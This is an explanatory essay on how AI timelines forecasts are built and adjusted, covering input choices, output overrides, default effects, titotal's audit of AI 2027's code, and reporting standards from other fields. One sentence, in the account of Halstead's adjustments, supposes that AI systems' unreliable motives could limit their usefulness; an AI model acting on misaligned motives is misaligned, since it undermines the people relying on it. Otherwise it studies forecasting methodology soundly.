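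Factors other than the model could also move a forecaster's timeline by years. According to Lifland and colleagues' records, Kokotajlo's median for such an AI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. The first two figures are rough because the team inferred them from the probability he gave to an earlier date. Even so, his median moved much further between 2018 and 2020 than it did after he began building timelines models.

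### A faster trend and a lower threshold

In December, Kokotajlo said he expected a slowdown but would shorten his forecast if benchmark trends kept up their pace. They did, and in April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Doubling time, Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
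| Required 80% horizon, Kokotajlo | 3 years | 1 year |
| Automated Coder median, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Automated Coder median, Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

The new doubling times rested partly on fresh data. METR had enlarged its task collection, which gave a faster trend, and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast growth seen since 2024. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also reanalysed the measurements they already had. The forecasters chose different values, four months and four and a half, so the data still left room for judgement.

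Kokotajlo made a different sort of revision. He lowered his required horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If a new system does more useful work than its measured horizon led people to expect, that can be evidence that they set the required horizon too high, but how far to lower it is still a guess.

In the simple horizon model, cutting the guessed requirement from three years to one removes log₂(3), or 1.58, doublings. At four months per doubling, this brings the forecast date forward by 6.3 months, compared with 8.7 months at the old doubling time.

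The effect of the faster doubling time depends on how many doublings remain. Suppose for simplicity that the present 80% horizon is one hour. The table shows the wait in months if every doubling takes the same time, and if each takes 8% less time than the last, which is the team's December median.

| Doubling time and required horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months, 3 years | 69 | 45 |
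| 4 months, 3 years | 50 | 32 |
| 4 months, 1 year | 44 | 30 |

On either curve, the new doubling time matters much more than the new threshold. It shortens the timeline by 19 months on the exponential curve and 12 on the superexponential one, while the new threshold shortens it by about 6 and 2.5. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half. These figures can't reproduce that shift exactly because the full model also includes research speedups and slower growth in computing power. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, and the update mentions no change to his threshold, which also suggests that the faster trend caused most of the shift.

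### Three ways to set the requirement

By August the team no longer wanted the forecast to depend on time horizons alone, partly because of the dispute over the growth curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, one based on coding uplift, which is also the basis of the three-parameter model, and one based on revenue. This changes the model's structure, although most of the model stays the same.

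The model applies the time horizon anchor by extending METR's trend until it reaches the required horizon and taking the effective compute at that point. The revenue anchor works the same way, using the leading AI developer's yearly revenue. Lifland and colleagues relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder.

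Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used a median of between fivefold and sevenfold for current annual growth. At those rates, each further tenfold rise takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12. The adjustment also stands in for factors the model leaves out, such as how much of a company's computing power serves customers.

For the uplift anchor, a forecaster enters how much AI speeds up coding now and how long that uplift takes to double. The model already calculates the uplift at each level of capability, so it can work out which level counts as an Automated Coder without a separate guess.

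Each forecaster runs the model with all three anchors and combines the resulting distributions in a weighted mixture. Lifland and colleagues give uplift the most weight because its value at the milestone is clearer than that of revenue or the time horizon, and because its growth looks closer to exponential than the time horizon's. However, time horizons are easier to measure than uplift. Revenue is less direct evidence of coding ability than either.

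The weights are also judged parameters, but they hardly affected the August median because the three anchors gave similar dates. They would matter much more if those dates were further apart. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, so the agreement struck him and made him slightly more confident.

The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. The same people chose all the inputs, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results first, but Lifland had seen the simpler uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters. The anchors also share the model's projections of computing power and research staff. If those projections are too optimistic, all three dates will be too early.

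Overall, the August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's, but several other changes make the comparison less exact. The developers corrected an approximation that had treated today's progress as if AI were not yet contributing to it, and so would have made the Automated Coder arrive too early. They also changed what the dates meant. Their documentation had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. From August, all the forecasts describe what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not show that the August dates were wrong.

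More data had not brought the forecasters much closer together. The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's Automated Coder medians was a little over two years in December and about two years in April. In August, a reader pointed out that their forecasts for expert-level AI were not converging either, and a team member agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by early October 2026. In the discussion under Lifland and colleagues' August update, another reader had asked whether OpenAI's Astra model influenced the forecast. The reply was that it had not, because the forecasting model is already meant to allow for a more powerful system arriving every few months. In April, by contrast, Kokotajlo had cut his required horizon by two-thirds because of a single system.

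## Adjustments by authors and users

A forecaster who runs the simple horizon model with Lifland's central values gets a wait of 73 months. If they have evidence that the doubling time is four months, they can enter that and get 65 months. If they think the model leaves out some obstacles, they can keep the inputs and add a year to the answer, which gives 85 months. If they simply feel that the wait should be about 60 months, they can lower the doubling time until the model produces that number, at 3.7 months.

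A reader can check a doubling time of four months against METR's data. They can also easily examine the extra year if the forecaster publishes the model's answer next to their own. But the figure of 3.7 months looks like an estimate of how fast horizons are growing when it is an opinion about the date, and readers can't tell this from the list of inputs.

### Changing the inputs

Anyone can change the inputs in the public versions of the Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model. Epoch AI built the playground for the Full Takeoff Model, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives Davidson's reasons for his best-guess values. For example, he puts the delay between designing a chip and selling it at one year. His conservative setting is 2.5 years, roughly the time it takes to build a new factory, and his aggressive setting is no delay.

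When Davidson announced the model in 2023, Kokotajlo suggested in a comment two ways to use the playground. One was for users to go through the five or ten most important parameters and enter their own values wherever they had an opinion. The other was for users to try to make the model match the future they already expected and see how hard that was. The second method is deliberate tuning, but it is harmless if users treat the result as a list of things they would have to believe to expect that future.

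In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a story about the next five years of AI, assuming that full automation would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. He later loaded Davidson's best-guess scenario and replaced its figure of 10³⁶ with his own. He listed a second change, to the returns to software research, as optional. In the resulting run, AI could automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress began in mid-2028. Under Davidson's own settings, full automation came in the early 2040s. Kokotajlo's run was close enough to what he had expected in 2021 that he tentatively adopted it as a companion to his story.

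Kokotajlo's requirement for full automation is 6.5 orders of magnitude below Davidson's. With the default gap of four orders of magnitude, it implies that AI could automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks after a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, only ten times the largest run Davidson mentions. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's requirement might still find 3 × 10²⁵ too low for a fifth of tasks and want a narrower gap.

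A reader of titotal's critique changed only one setting on the AI Futures Model's website, making every doubling of the time horizon equally hard, and the Automated Coder's arrival moved to 2042. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo got 2034 when he made the same change with his own parameters. The eight-year difference must come from the other settings. The reader did not say whose values those were, but the site originally opened with Lifland's, which give later dates than Kokotajlo's.

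Some users publish several sets of inputs. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, the re-run of Davidson's model that gave 2030, has three scenarios, which reach full automation in 2026 (aggressive), 2027 or 2028 (central), and 2035 (conservative). The mean is later than the central date because the conservative date is much further from it than the aggressive date is.

### The influence of defaults

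A visitor who moves one slider accepts the default for every other parameter. Defaults probably also affect the values people choose for the parameters they do change. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member states were African. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. The wheel had nothing to do with the question, whereas a modeller chose the slider's starting position for a reason, so it makes some sense to stay near it. But if many users of one site do so, their forecasts are less independent than they look.

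One commenter on Davidson's announcement worried about how the default compute requirement would influence people who fund AI research. The commenter believed, without a survey to support it, that most AI safety researchers would choose a value between 10²⁹ and 10³³ operations, well below Davidson's 10³⁶. They also suspected that funders treated the weights in Cotra's biological anchors report, which inspired Davidson's framework, as a justified default instead of one person's choice. The choice matters a lot. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10³¹, his median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

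A default also caused the press mix-up between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. The AI Futures Model's website first opened with Lifland's parameters, with a note in the top left corner identifying them as his. But according to Lifland and colleagues, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* treated the displayed date as Kokotajlo's view. The team then changed the default to Kokotajlo's parameters to reduce the confusion. In the comments on their January 2026 post, Lifland and colleagues said that they had written to each publication's contact address, and that the only one to reply denied making a mistake.

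The new default makes journalists less likely to attribute the date to the wrong person. It also changes the date casual visitors take away, although neither forecaster has changed his mind. A reader of AI Futures Project's December post wrote that the median for the Automated Coder had moved from 2027 to 2031. Kokotajlo replied that for him the move was more like 2027 to 2029, because he and Lifland prefer different settings.

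The default can also include a choice of model structure. Since August 2026 the site has opened with the version based on coding uplift. The versions based on time horizons and revenue are in a menu, so a visitor who reviews every slider could still miss that choice.

### Overriding the output

AI Futures Project's forecasters also adjust the model's results directly. The table compares some of the model's outputs under each forecaster's own parameters with the all-things-considered forecasts that forecaster published.

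| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Model's output | Stated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Median for superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median for Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | 90th percentile for Automated Coder | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Superintelligence within three years of Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |
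| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2035 | nearly 90% | 80% |

In December, Lifland gave two main reasons for moving the forecast for the Automated Coder later. He expected the model to have undiscovered limitations and mistakes. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress, whereas the model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. His adjustments moved the distribution later and also widened it. Measured from the end of 2025, the time to his median grew by about 30% and the time to his 90th percentile by about 60%.

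Lifland adjusted the model's forecasts for later milestones in the opposite direction, making them earlier. Lifland and colleagues report that his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was January 2035, about a year and a half before the model's. He thought the model's progress after the Automated Coder was too slow because it leaves out AI systems that automate hardware research and the wider economy. The model's medians for the Automated Coder and expert-level AI were about five and a half years apart, compared with two and a half years for his own.

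Kokotajlo kept his median in December but widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no human-level AI in 2050. He extended the distribution towards later dates out of caution, and towards earlier dates because of intuition and some private information that readers have no way to assess.

Brendan Halstead, the August update's third author, thought the model's probabilities for the Automated Coder were too confident. In effect, he moved ten percentage points from before January 2030 to after January 2035, leaving the probability in between unchanged at about 20%. Some of the factors he listed favoured an earlier arrival. He expected companies to spend more on computing than the model assumed, and early results from an unpublished test suggested that AI systems were already as good as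 human experts at choosing research directions. He weighed these against unknown obstacles and the possibility that AI systems' poor judgement or unreliable motives would limit their usefulness.

For the period after the Automated Coder, Halstead applied rules to each simulation run. He gave each run a maximum length, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, to allow for automated hardware research. In a quarter of runs he also imposed a minimum of six months, in case real research has steps that the model leaves out. These numbers are also guesses, but another forecaster could apply the same rules to their own runs or change one of them, which is much harder with a percentile that someone has adjusted by intuition.

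Forecasters can also override results inside a model. The gaps method in AI 2027 starts from the date when AI systems reach a very high score on RE-Bench. To help estimate that date, the forecasters fitted a curve to past scores, then adjusted the result for other considerations and used the adjusted date as an input. titotal thought they should have used the unadjusted date from the curve. Lifland strongly favours such adjustments, but he agreed that the write-up should have made this one clearer, because readers could think the date came straight from the data.

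### Whether overrides improve forecasts

The best evidence comes from companies that forecast demand. Typically, software extrapolates past sales and a planner then changes some of the results by hand, so researchers can compare both forecasts with what the company sold. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies.

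On average, the planners' changes improved accuracy in three of the four. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. This is probably because planners make large changes when they have information that the software lacks, such as the date of a sales promotion, and small ones when they think they see a pattern in random variation. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones. Planners also made upward changes more often when sales were about to fall short of the software's forecast, which suggests that they were too optimistic about their own products.

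Economists have long made similar changes to the output of macroeconomic models. *The role of judgment in macroeconomic forecasting accuracy* (McNees, 1990) found that American forecasters' adjustments helped more often than not, but tended to be too large. *One model and various experts* (Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser, 2011) compared the forecasts that the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau published between 1997 and 2008 with those it would have published if its experts had not adjusted the model. The experts' forecasts were far more accurate than the model's, especially over short periods, and less often biased.

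People also seem to want some control over a forecast, whether or not they use it well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid participants to predict students' results on a maths test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model that they knew made errors. About a third chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentile points. In a second experiment, the model was about as popular with a limit of 2 points as with a limit of 10. Participants who could make changes performed better overall because more of them relied on the model.

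The same experiments give a reason for caution about interactive sites. In the third experiment, people who had been able to modify the model were more likely to believe that it predicted test scores better than they did. The researchers had data on the model's accuracy, which showed that this belief was correct. Moving a slider on an AI timelines site might increase a visitor's trust in the same way, but nobody has comparable data on how well those models predict the arrival of an Automated Coder.

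The findings on accuracy apply only weakly to AI timelines. Planners see the results of their changes every month and can learn from them, but AI forecasters will see the first Automated Coder arrive only once. If it arrives in 2031, we will still have little evidence of whether Lifland was right to move his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The Dutch experts also did best over short periods, but AI forecasters are adjusting dates years or decades away.

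The distinction between specific information and a general sense that the number is wrong might apply here too. Lifland's point about data is specific, like a planner's knowledge of a promotion, because it concerns something the model treats crudely. His allowance for unknown mistakes is more general, though experience with the previous model supports it. He made the same allowance in April 2025, when he set his median for a superhuman coder at 2030 instead of December 2028. The team later found that the model had handled diminishing returns badly and contained a bug, and by December he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. So far, he has compared that override only with a newer model, not with an outcome.

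An earlier override by Lifland seems to have worked less well. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was about 2060, partly because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates and corrected for it. A year later, according to Lifland and colleagues, he concluded that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median to about 2050. By mid-2024 it was 2035. Kokotajlo has argued that there are also biases towards late dates, because people who predict dramatic change risk sounding like cranks. He prefers to argue about the evidence instead of guessing which bias is stronger. That seems sensible, since nobody knows much about the size of either bias.

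Forecasters could learn more by overriding predictions they can check soon. AI Futures Project lists a January 2026 post about forecasting that year's benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. If the team recorded both the model's output and an adjusted number for such quantities, it could see after a few years whether its adjustments usually help. The results would still be weak evidence about the distant end of the distribution.

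### Going back to the inputs

In June 2025, another commenter in the discussion of titotal's critique made the harsher charge that the AI 2027 model's technical details were, they suspected, free parameters that the forecasters had tuned to support their intuitions. The commenter thought modellers might as well draw the graph by hand if they choose the curve, the result depends heavily on one number, and they pick the number that feels right.

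Lifland partly agreed. He said he had tried not to fit the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He also said the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts. However, he thought METR's horizon measurements and RE-Bench gave the model empirical support, and he said the modelling had changed his views and Kokotajlo's.

The team's records support him on this last point. Lifland and colleagues report that early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected, and that in December 2024 he moved his median for expert-level AI from 2035 to 2032, partly for that reason. Corrections to the model helped move his median back to 2033 the following July, and early results from the model's successor moved it to 2035 in November. In December 2025 Kokotajlo noticed that the new model gave later dates than his intuition did, decided his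 intuition was probably wrong, and mostly went with the model. Forecasters who thoroughly tuned their inputs to produce the dates they expected would not keep getting surprising results. But these are the forecasters' own accounts, and they don't rule out a milder kind of tuning, in which someone looks harder for mistakes when a date seems wrong than when it seems right.

The year in AI 2027's title also didn't come from the model. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft of the scenario in early 2024, more than a year before publication, and that the timelines forecast came late in the project. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes and used the forecast mainly to explain its reasoning. One defender of the project said readers should treat the forecast as a check that the scenario didn't contradict known trends. The critic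 replied that someone who can choose both the curve and its parameters can find a trend to fit almost any scenario. That slightly overstates the problem, since data limit some parameters. But AI 2027's superexponential curve gives similar dates for a huge range of required horizons, so a check based on it would rarely fail.

Kokotajlo faced the same charge over an older model. He had replaced each value in Cotra's spreadsheet with one he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030 instead of her 2050. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the parameters followed. Kokotajlo answered that he thought using the model had changed his intuitions, though it was hard to be sure. The dates are consistent with his answer, since his median fell from roughly 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November, and Cotra's report appeared in between. But GPT-3 also appeared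 in that period, and it changed many people's expectations. Kokotajlo accepts that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but he doesn't regard this as a fault, and sees a model as a way to express, refine and sometimes change intuitions.

It is often right to revise a model's inputs after seeing its output. A strange date can reveal a bug, and Davidson was right to redraw parameters that implied AI could already do far more work than it was doing. He was comparing the output with something he could observe. A forecaster who instead compares it with a date they already believe in can count that belief twice. Suppose the model gives 2032, the forecaster's intuitive estimate is 2028, and they want to weight the two equally, which should give 2030. If they first adjust the inputs until the model gives 2030 and then average that with their own estimate, they get 2029, which gives their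 intuition three-quarters of the weight.

One protection is to choose the inputs before seeing the results. Lifland told AXRP that he did this when he estimated how much easier later doublings of the time horizon would be. He also gave some weight to fitting past horizons, which felt to him a bit like cheating because his belief in eventual superexponential growth didn't depend on those data. Fitting a parameter to past data is less worrying than fitting it to a preferred date, because the data are at least independent of the forecaster's judgment.

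The forecasters tried to do the same for the August 2026 update. They disclosed that Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output, which helps readers see which inputs deserve extra suspicion. But not looking at the output offers less protection as forecasters gain experience, because someone who has worked with these models for two years knows which way each parameter moves the date. They could even work out the simple uplift model's answer in their head, since it is only a little over four doublings of five months each.

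### Three methods and one forecaster

In August, Kokotajlo's guessed inputs for time horizons, revenue and coding uplift all led to nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He then considered a fourth method, which compares real events with the AI 2027 scenario. If progress continued at about 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. He moved the model's date one month earlier to account for this method.

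The agreement is evidence that his beliefs are consistent. If he had chosen a required revenue that AI companies would not reach until 2040 and an uplift that they would reach in 2027, he would have known that something was wrong. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the date is right, because one person's sense of how close the milestone is could influence every input. Someone who expects it soon may choose a short required horizon, a modest revenue threshold and a high present uplift without noticing the pattern.

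Kokotajlo had also linked two of the methods in April, when he lowered his required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If a system's usefulness to programmers helps determine the required horizon, the horizon method already uses some of the evidence behind the uplift method. The fourth method is not independent either, because its 75% comes from comparing real events with a scenario whose pace Kokotajlo and his colleagues set.

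Shared errors reduce what a forecaster gains from using several methods. If each method's date has a standard deviation of three years, the average of three methods with independent errors has a standard deviation of 1.7 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, it is 2.7 years, hardly better than one method alone. Shared errors also make agreement more common, so close agreement is partly a sign that the methods share errors. Two methods with independent errors would give dates within a year of each other about 19% of the time, compared with 33% at a correlation of 0.7.

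A better test would compare methods across people. Lifland and Halstead also used all three methods in August, so the team could put nine dates in a grid, with a row for each forecaster and a column for each method. If the dates were close together within each row but far apart between rows, the forecasts would depend mostly on who chose the inputs. The team could also have a different person set the inputs for each method, without seeing the others' values or results. If the three dates still agreed, one person's expectations would be a less likely explanation, although all three would still depend on the model's projections of computing power and research staff.

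## How sensitivity should be reported

Outsiders can find out whether a forecast depends mostly on data or on whoever chose its inputs, but only if the forecasters publish enough to work with. A median date and an interval tell them very little. To judge the forecast, a reader needs:

- every parameter, with its value and range, where the number came from and who chose it
- the structural choices, with results for the alternatives that the modellers tried
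- the effects of changing parameters together as well as singly
- the input values that would reverse the main conclusion
- the model's raw output, kept apart from any adjusted forecast
- the code, with a version number and a log of changes

No existing standard seems to cover the whole list, but modellers in other fields have rules for most of it.

### Rules from other fields

In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, proposed a notation called NUSAP that suits the first item well. A modeller who uses it describes each number under five headings, which *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2016) lists as numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is the range, the assessment describes how reliable the number is, and the pedigree records how someone arrived at it. Pedigree distinguishes two of AI 2027's inputs that look like the same sort of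 number, the present horizon of 15 minutes, which METR measured, and the required horizon of 10 working years, which Lifland estimated.

In 2012 a joint task force of two professional societies, ISPOR and SMDM, advised health economic modellers never to leave a parameter out of an uncertainty analysis for lack of information, and to give it a very wide range instead. The fixed 10% in AI 2027's original superexponential curve would have gone against this advice. The task force also advised modellers to test any structural assumption they had been unsure about while building the model.

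Readers need to know a model's structure before they can suggest alternatives. Ecologists use a template called ODD (overview, design concepts, details) to describe simulation models in the same order, down to the equations and starting values. AI 2027's write-up of its timelines model contained almost no equations, so titotal had to work out the superexponential formula from a one-sentence description and then compare it with the code.

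The requirement to vary parameters together is central to sensitivity auditing, which extends sensitivity analysis to models that inform policy. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) sets out seven rules for it. One, as worded in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017), is to explore "holistically the entire space of the assumptions". Another is to ask whether the mathematics makes the issue clearer or hides it. That question is worth asking about an AI timelines model, but two auditors could easily agree on which parameters the modellers varied and still disagree about whether the mathematics helped.

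Health economists use threshold analysis to find the inputs that would reverse a conclusion, such as the price at which a drug stops being worth buying. Rules about adjusted forecasts are harder to find. The research on sales forecasts shows why forecasters should keep both the original and adjusted forecasts. If the companies had saved only the final versions, nobody could have measured whether the planners' changes helped.

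Epidemic forecasters have the most directly relevant rules on code. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, drew up a checklist called EPIFORGE after finding that their field had none. They kept items that a panel of 46 modellers and model users rated, on average, at least 8 out of 10 for importance, and discussed borderline ones at a final meeting. Under the checklist, forecasters should publish their code or explain why they can't, cite their data sources, describe how they processed the data, and say whether they made the forecast before or after the events it covers.

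Two other EPIFORGE items would improve AI timelines forecasts. Forecasters should compare their model with a simpler benchmark, such as a plain exponential trend for time horizons, and justify how far ahead they are forecasting. However, Pollett and colleagues treat sensitivity analysis as only one of several ways to present uncertainty, so a forecaster could complete the whole checklist without telling readers which input matters most.

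Published code can still differ from the published description. TRACE, a documentation format from ecology, has a section for checking that the two match, along with sections for sensitivity analysis and for comparing the output with independent data. The British government's Aqua Book, which the Treasury first issued in 2015, sets out separate roles for the people who commission an analysis, carry it out and check it, and calls for more checking when more depends on the result.

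### An audit of published analyses

Modellers do not always follow the available rules. In a review published in 2019 (preprint 2017), Saltelli and colleagues examined highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis from many disciplines to see whether the researchers had varied inputs together or only one at a time. Many of the analyses did not properly explore the possible combinations of inputs, although the results varied between disciplines.

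The test was easy to pass. Running a Monte Carlo simulation and inspecting scatterplots of the output against each input was enough, and so was Morris screening. METR's plots for its simpler timelines model would pass, but Davidson's ranking of seven parameters would fail because he varied each one separately.

The audit is an imperfect measure of how often sensitivity analyses mislead people. It covered highly cited papers, which are not a random sample. The reviewers also favour the methods that pass, and they admit that they can't speak for everyone who does this work. Some of the papers that failed may have reached sound conclusions anyway, if the effects of their inputs were additive.

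Saltelli and colleagues also consider why modellers keep using the weaker method. Many never learned another one, and many feel safer keeping inputs close to their central values. Moving several inputs at once makes a model more likely to crash or malfunction, but the authors count this as an advantage because it exposes errors in the code. They also suspect that some modellers don't want to see how wide the full range of results is. Such modellers may narrow the input ranges until the output looks acceptable, so a sensitivity audit includes checking whether anyone has shrunk or inflated the ranges.

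### What open code revealed about AI 2027

The AI 2027 team published the code for its timelines model, only about 300 lines long. The team said hundreds of people had reviewed the text of AI 2027, although some saw only parts of it. In June 2025, titotal compared the code with the write-up and found several places where they didn't match.

The most important mismatch was in the starting point of the gaps method, the date when AI systems score 1.5 on RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic took that score to be the level of the best human. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, which gave an 80% probability of a date between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation code did not contain this curve and instead drew the date from a range each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

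titotal originally called this a falsehood, partly because he thought the write-up never mentioned the hand-entered dates. They were in a table that he had missed, so he corrected his post, withdrew the word and apologised. He still thought the write-up gave the impression that the fitted curve fed into the simulation. Lifland had told him that the curve only "informed" the dates.

To fit the curve, Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess the highest score that AI systems could ever reach on RE-Bench. They chose 2.0, tested values from 1.75 to 2.25, and reported that the forecast hardly changed. titotal pointed out that this whole range is above the 1.5 threshold. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach the threshold.

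When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve levelled off at roughly the scores AI systems had already reached. Lifland replied that this made no sense as a limit, because METR's reference solutions scored twice as high. That is a good reason to reject the fit, which titotal didn't believe either, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling of 1.4. A reader who saw only the published test would not learn that the date depends on the ceiling being above 1.5.

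A graph of rising time horizons was more misleading, because it reached far more people than the write-up. It appeared on the AI 2027 website, and team members shared versions of it elsewhere. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. In the simple horizon model, using 15% instead makes the date for Lifland's required horizon nine months earlier. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest systems in METR's data.

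titotal found no trace of the graph in the code. Lifland confirmed that the timelines model had not produced it and that the team had meant it only to give a rough sense of the forecast. He then plotted simulation runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the graph did not represent them well.

With the code, titotal could also run the model backwards. Its equations implied that help from AI had made AI progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. In the write-up, Jurkovic estimated that such help had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Readers of the text alone could not have noticed the contradiction, because it came from the shape of an equation that the text didn't contain.

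Missing version information caused further confusion. titotal had written most of his critique when the website switched to Lifland's updated model, which the team had not yet announced. Most of the new equations were still unexplained, so titotal gave only first impressions of them. He also suspected that the original code counted from the day someone ran it, in which case the same inputs would give different dates in different weeks.

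Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewards people for finding mistakes. They accepted his criticism of the graph and withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They also agreed that their RE-Bench dates were inconsistent with their own projection of time horizons, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench. They still defended their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it might.

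Publishing the code led to corrections. But they came two months after publication, after almost a million people had visited the website, and they depended on a physicist willing to spend his spare time on the problem.

### Who checks the models

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that such checking is too rare for models that forecast AI from trends in computing power, including Cotra's and Davidson's. They say that researchers outside the original teams have not systematically tried to reproduce the results of influential models, find coding errors or test other assumptions. They recommend paying independent groups to rebuild the models and test their key parameters, and paying other groups to look for scenarios in which the forecasts fail. They also call for a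 shared record of each model's assumptions.

Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of the RAND report, while researchers directed the work and checked and revised the text. They describe correcting false citations and muddled concepts, but at least one muddled concept seems to remain. The report describes takeoff in Davidson's model as the time from human-level AI to much more capable systems, whereas Davidson's takeoff ends when AI can automate every cognitive task. The researchers also say they did not do a systematic review, so they could have missed some outside checks.

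Several such checks exist. Sarma and colleagues themselves cite Crox's re-run of Davidson's model and earlier critiques of Cotra's central assumptions, and both titotal and Peter Johnson examined AI 2027's model. These people chose what to examine, and none was responsible for checking the next version. Their work shows that one careful outsider can find a lot, but it doesn't contradict RAND's finding, which is about systematic checking.

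How much an outsider can do depends on what the developers provide. The table compares the main things on offer for three models.

| What a reader needs | AI Futures Model | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inputs | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, each separately | Davidson | Epoch AI's researchers |
| Values and ranges | Each forecaster's settings | Best-guess, conservative and aggressive settings, with reasons | Default settings that readers can change |
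| Structural alternatives | Three anchors, and checkboxes for whole features | Results with and without the speedup from automation | Settings for how strongly AI and human work depend on each other |
| Single changes | Individual tests in posts, and sliders | Ranking of seven parameters, and a playground | Readers can make them online |
| Joint changes | Monte Carlo simulation | Monte Carlo simulations | Readers can make them online |
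| Raw and adjusted forecasts | Both, for each forecaster | Model output | Model output |
| Code and changes | Posts that explain each revision | Mathematical description and public code repository | Interactive tool |

The AI Futures Project does best at showing who made each judgement and why a forecast has changed. Davidson's strength is giving reasons for each setting. Epoch AI also summarises 10,000 draws of his model's parameters and invites readers to report problems through the code repository.

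With any of the three models, readers can find out what would reverse a conclusion by changing an input until the date moves far enough. This is easy for one parameter, but finding pairs of modest changes that have the same effect takes much longer. The developers could do that search once for everybody.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal did not object to people building rough models as an exercise. He objected to presenting one as rigorous research, attaching it to a vivid story and promoting it to a huge audience, some of whom then based life decisions on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that theirs was still the best timelines model available, or at least the "least bad", and challenged critics to produce a better one. They also argued that publishing it let other people criticise and improve it, and titotal's own critique is good evidence for that.

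Being the best available model is a weak defence if every model is poor. A commenter on the critique said that an analysis doesn't become rigorous because its rivals are worse. In a related discussion, another commenter gave two examples of models that may have done more harm than good. One was the economist Paul Samuelson's forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. The other was the 2010 paper *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which left five of the 20 countries out of a spreadsheet average and which politicians cited to support spending cuts.

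The debt paper supports both sides. It influenced policy for about three years before anybody found the mistake, so publication did some damage. But critics found the mistake only after they obtained the original spreadsheet. If the economists had released their working file with the paper, someone might have found the error before governments relied on the result.

People who ignore a model still have to decide what to do. titotal recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. A writer who works on AI governance answered that such plans may not exist. Someone who expects human-level AI in three years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 might spend a decade building expertise. Carrying on as before usually means betting on the later date. Even a poor forecast could help people choose, as long as they know how poor it is.

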